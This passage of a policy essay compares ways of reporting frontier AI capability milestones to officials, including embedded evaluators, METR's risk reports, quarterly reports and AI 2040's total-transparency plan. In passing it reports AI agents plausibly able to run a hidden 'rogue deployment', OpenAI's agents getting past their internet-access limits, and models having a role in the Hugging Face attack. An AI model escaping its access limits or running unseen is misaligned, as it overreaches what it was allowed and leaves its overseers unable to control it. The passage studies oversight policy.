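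The main advantage of standing access is that evaluators can see a problem before the company has written anything about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also wants evaluators to see the company's monitoring and procedures, because many risks depend on these as much as on the model.

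#### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, was a trial of periodic outside assessment. It covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

The companies answered a questionnaire, and their lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. METR had to justify each question by explaining how it related to the risk, which left little room to find problems METR had not anticipated. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence.

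The report gave useful warning of a general danger, but it could not warn of particular events. On 26 May, a week after publication, OpenAI's agents got past the limits on their internet access. If METR had published an assessment every three months, the next would have appeared around 19 August, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack.

#### What embedded staff found at Anthropic

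METR had much closer access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews, examined internal data and took no payment.

This access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of an August risk report stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference in wording mattered because a doubling is one way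 to meet Anthropic's AI research threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. This is strong evidence that outsiders with good access can reach a different conclusion from the company's on a question that no single test can settle.

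However, METR did not publish the review until 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it assessed and 85 days after its staff started work. A quarterly report could have been as fast. Embedded evaluators may know about a milestone within hours, but officials won't know unless the evaluators have a duty to tell them.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Amodei's original description mentioned reporting incidents but not capability milestones. A law could require evaluators to notify officials directly within a fixed time of finding evidence of a milestone.

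#### Redactions and independence

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Redactions can remove most of the evidence from a report while leaving its conclusion intact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Confidential notices to a government would avoid much of this problem because rivals would not see them.

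OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors, and Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

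Funding could also weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

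Evaluators also need enough influence to change what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Even a well-run programme would be expensive. Placing six evaluators at each of ten developers would require 60 people, more than the roughly 50 specialists CAISI's whole budget could pay for.

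### AI 2040 and research in the open

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, goes much further in its plan for managing the development of superhuman AI. AI 2040 recommends "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly all AI research immediately, including code, algorithms, experiments and training runs. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI together.

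Companies would do this research in special data centres that log their work. Model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay inside. Anyone could request the rest, and a public database would hold a copy of everything that left. Each centre could send out only about one megabyte of data per second in total, so copying a one-terabyte set of weights would take almost 12 days.

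Outsiders could also buy computing power in these centres and run experiments on partly trained models. A university team could test a new model's cyber abilities without waiting for the company to do so. The developer would then have little left to report, but someone would still have to notice the important result among all the others.

The authors' main argument for total transparency is that it would improve decisions by governments and companies. The people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it, so they have a conflict of interest when they advise on regulation. With total transparency, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes in the developer's safety arguments. The authors also argue that companies and governments would find it harder to abuse their power, for instance by secretly training a model to serve their own interests. Finally,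 they expect companies to race less for better algorithms if rivals could copy them immediately.

The main drawback is that secret AI projects could copy the methods too. The authors very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. They estimate that 47% would still leak if auditors inside the centres released partly redacted reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors were confined to the centres.

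The paper accepts this drawback on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, and that the agreement would limit how many new methods anyone develops. That defence is much weaker without the agreement, because a US law that made American companies' methods public while foreign rivals kept theirs secret would give up much of the companies' lead without slowing anyone else down. The paper also acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, and that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan.

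### How the alternatives compare with a deadline

The table uses the AI Incident Reporting Act's seven days as an example of an event-based deadline.

| Arrangement | Longest possible silence | Workload | Dependence on the company's judgement | If progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day deadline after a finding | Seven days if the company recognises the finding, otherwise no limit | Short notices, then longer confirmed reports | High | Still useful, if tests keep pace |
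| Quarterly report | About 90 days, or longer with exemptions | Four long reports a year | Low for timing, high for contents | Poor unless the interval shrinks |
| Report after internal use begins | 14 days for abilities already known, longer for later discoveries | Depends on how often models change | Moderate | Good, but reports become frequent |
| Embedded evaluators | No limit without a duty to report | High, mostly for the evaluators | Low if access is good | Good, if evaluators can keep up |
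| AI 2040 | Almost none for the data, but someone must notice the result | Very high at first | Low | Good, if outsiders can keep up |

Quarterly reports might not take less work than a deadline. Ten developers would send 40 a year, compared with the 36 provisional notices in the earlier example. If AI reports took as long as nuclear ones, which take 80 hours for a written report and four for a quick notice, the quarterly reports would take 3,200 hours. The notices would take 144 hours, or about 3,000 if each led to a full report. Companies already send California quarterly summaries, so some of the work would overlap.

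Periodic reports are most useful when a company has failed to recognise a milestone, because they limit how long it can go without reporting. They also suit gradual changes, such as faster AI research, that may never produce a clear event. A deadline is much better for a sudden result, such as a model's first successful attack on an up-to-date browser, because software makers could use the weeks before the next quarterly report to prepare.

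### Using both

A law could require prompt notice of each milestone a developer recognises and a quarterly report on everything else. Suppose developers recognise 80% of milestones and report them after seven days, while the other 20% appear in the next quarterly report, after an average of 45 days. The average wait would be about 15 days (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 45), compared with 45 for quarterly reports alone. With only the deadline, officials might never hear about the other 20%.

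This works only if the quarterly report includes evidence the company didn't think warranted a notice. It should list every model in internal use, the main tests and their dates, surprising observations by staff, and findings the company decided not to report. Officials could then ask why an impressive result from January had not led to a notice. To keep the result hidden, a company would also have to leave it out of the quarterly report, and that omission would be harder to explain as an honest difference of opinion.

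Embedded evaluators could check both kinds of report, and their written findings could start the reporting window, as an auditor's warning can for a Form 8-K. Smaller developers might have no embedded evaluators, so the legal duty to report should not depend on these evaluators.

The law should also prevent developers from waiting until the quarterly report to disclose a milestone. A developer that found a dangerous cyber capability on 2 January might argue that a report due on 31 March would cover it. The notice should have its own deadline, and the quarterly report could then refer to it and add later test results.
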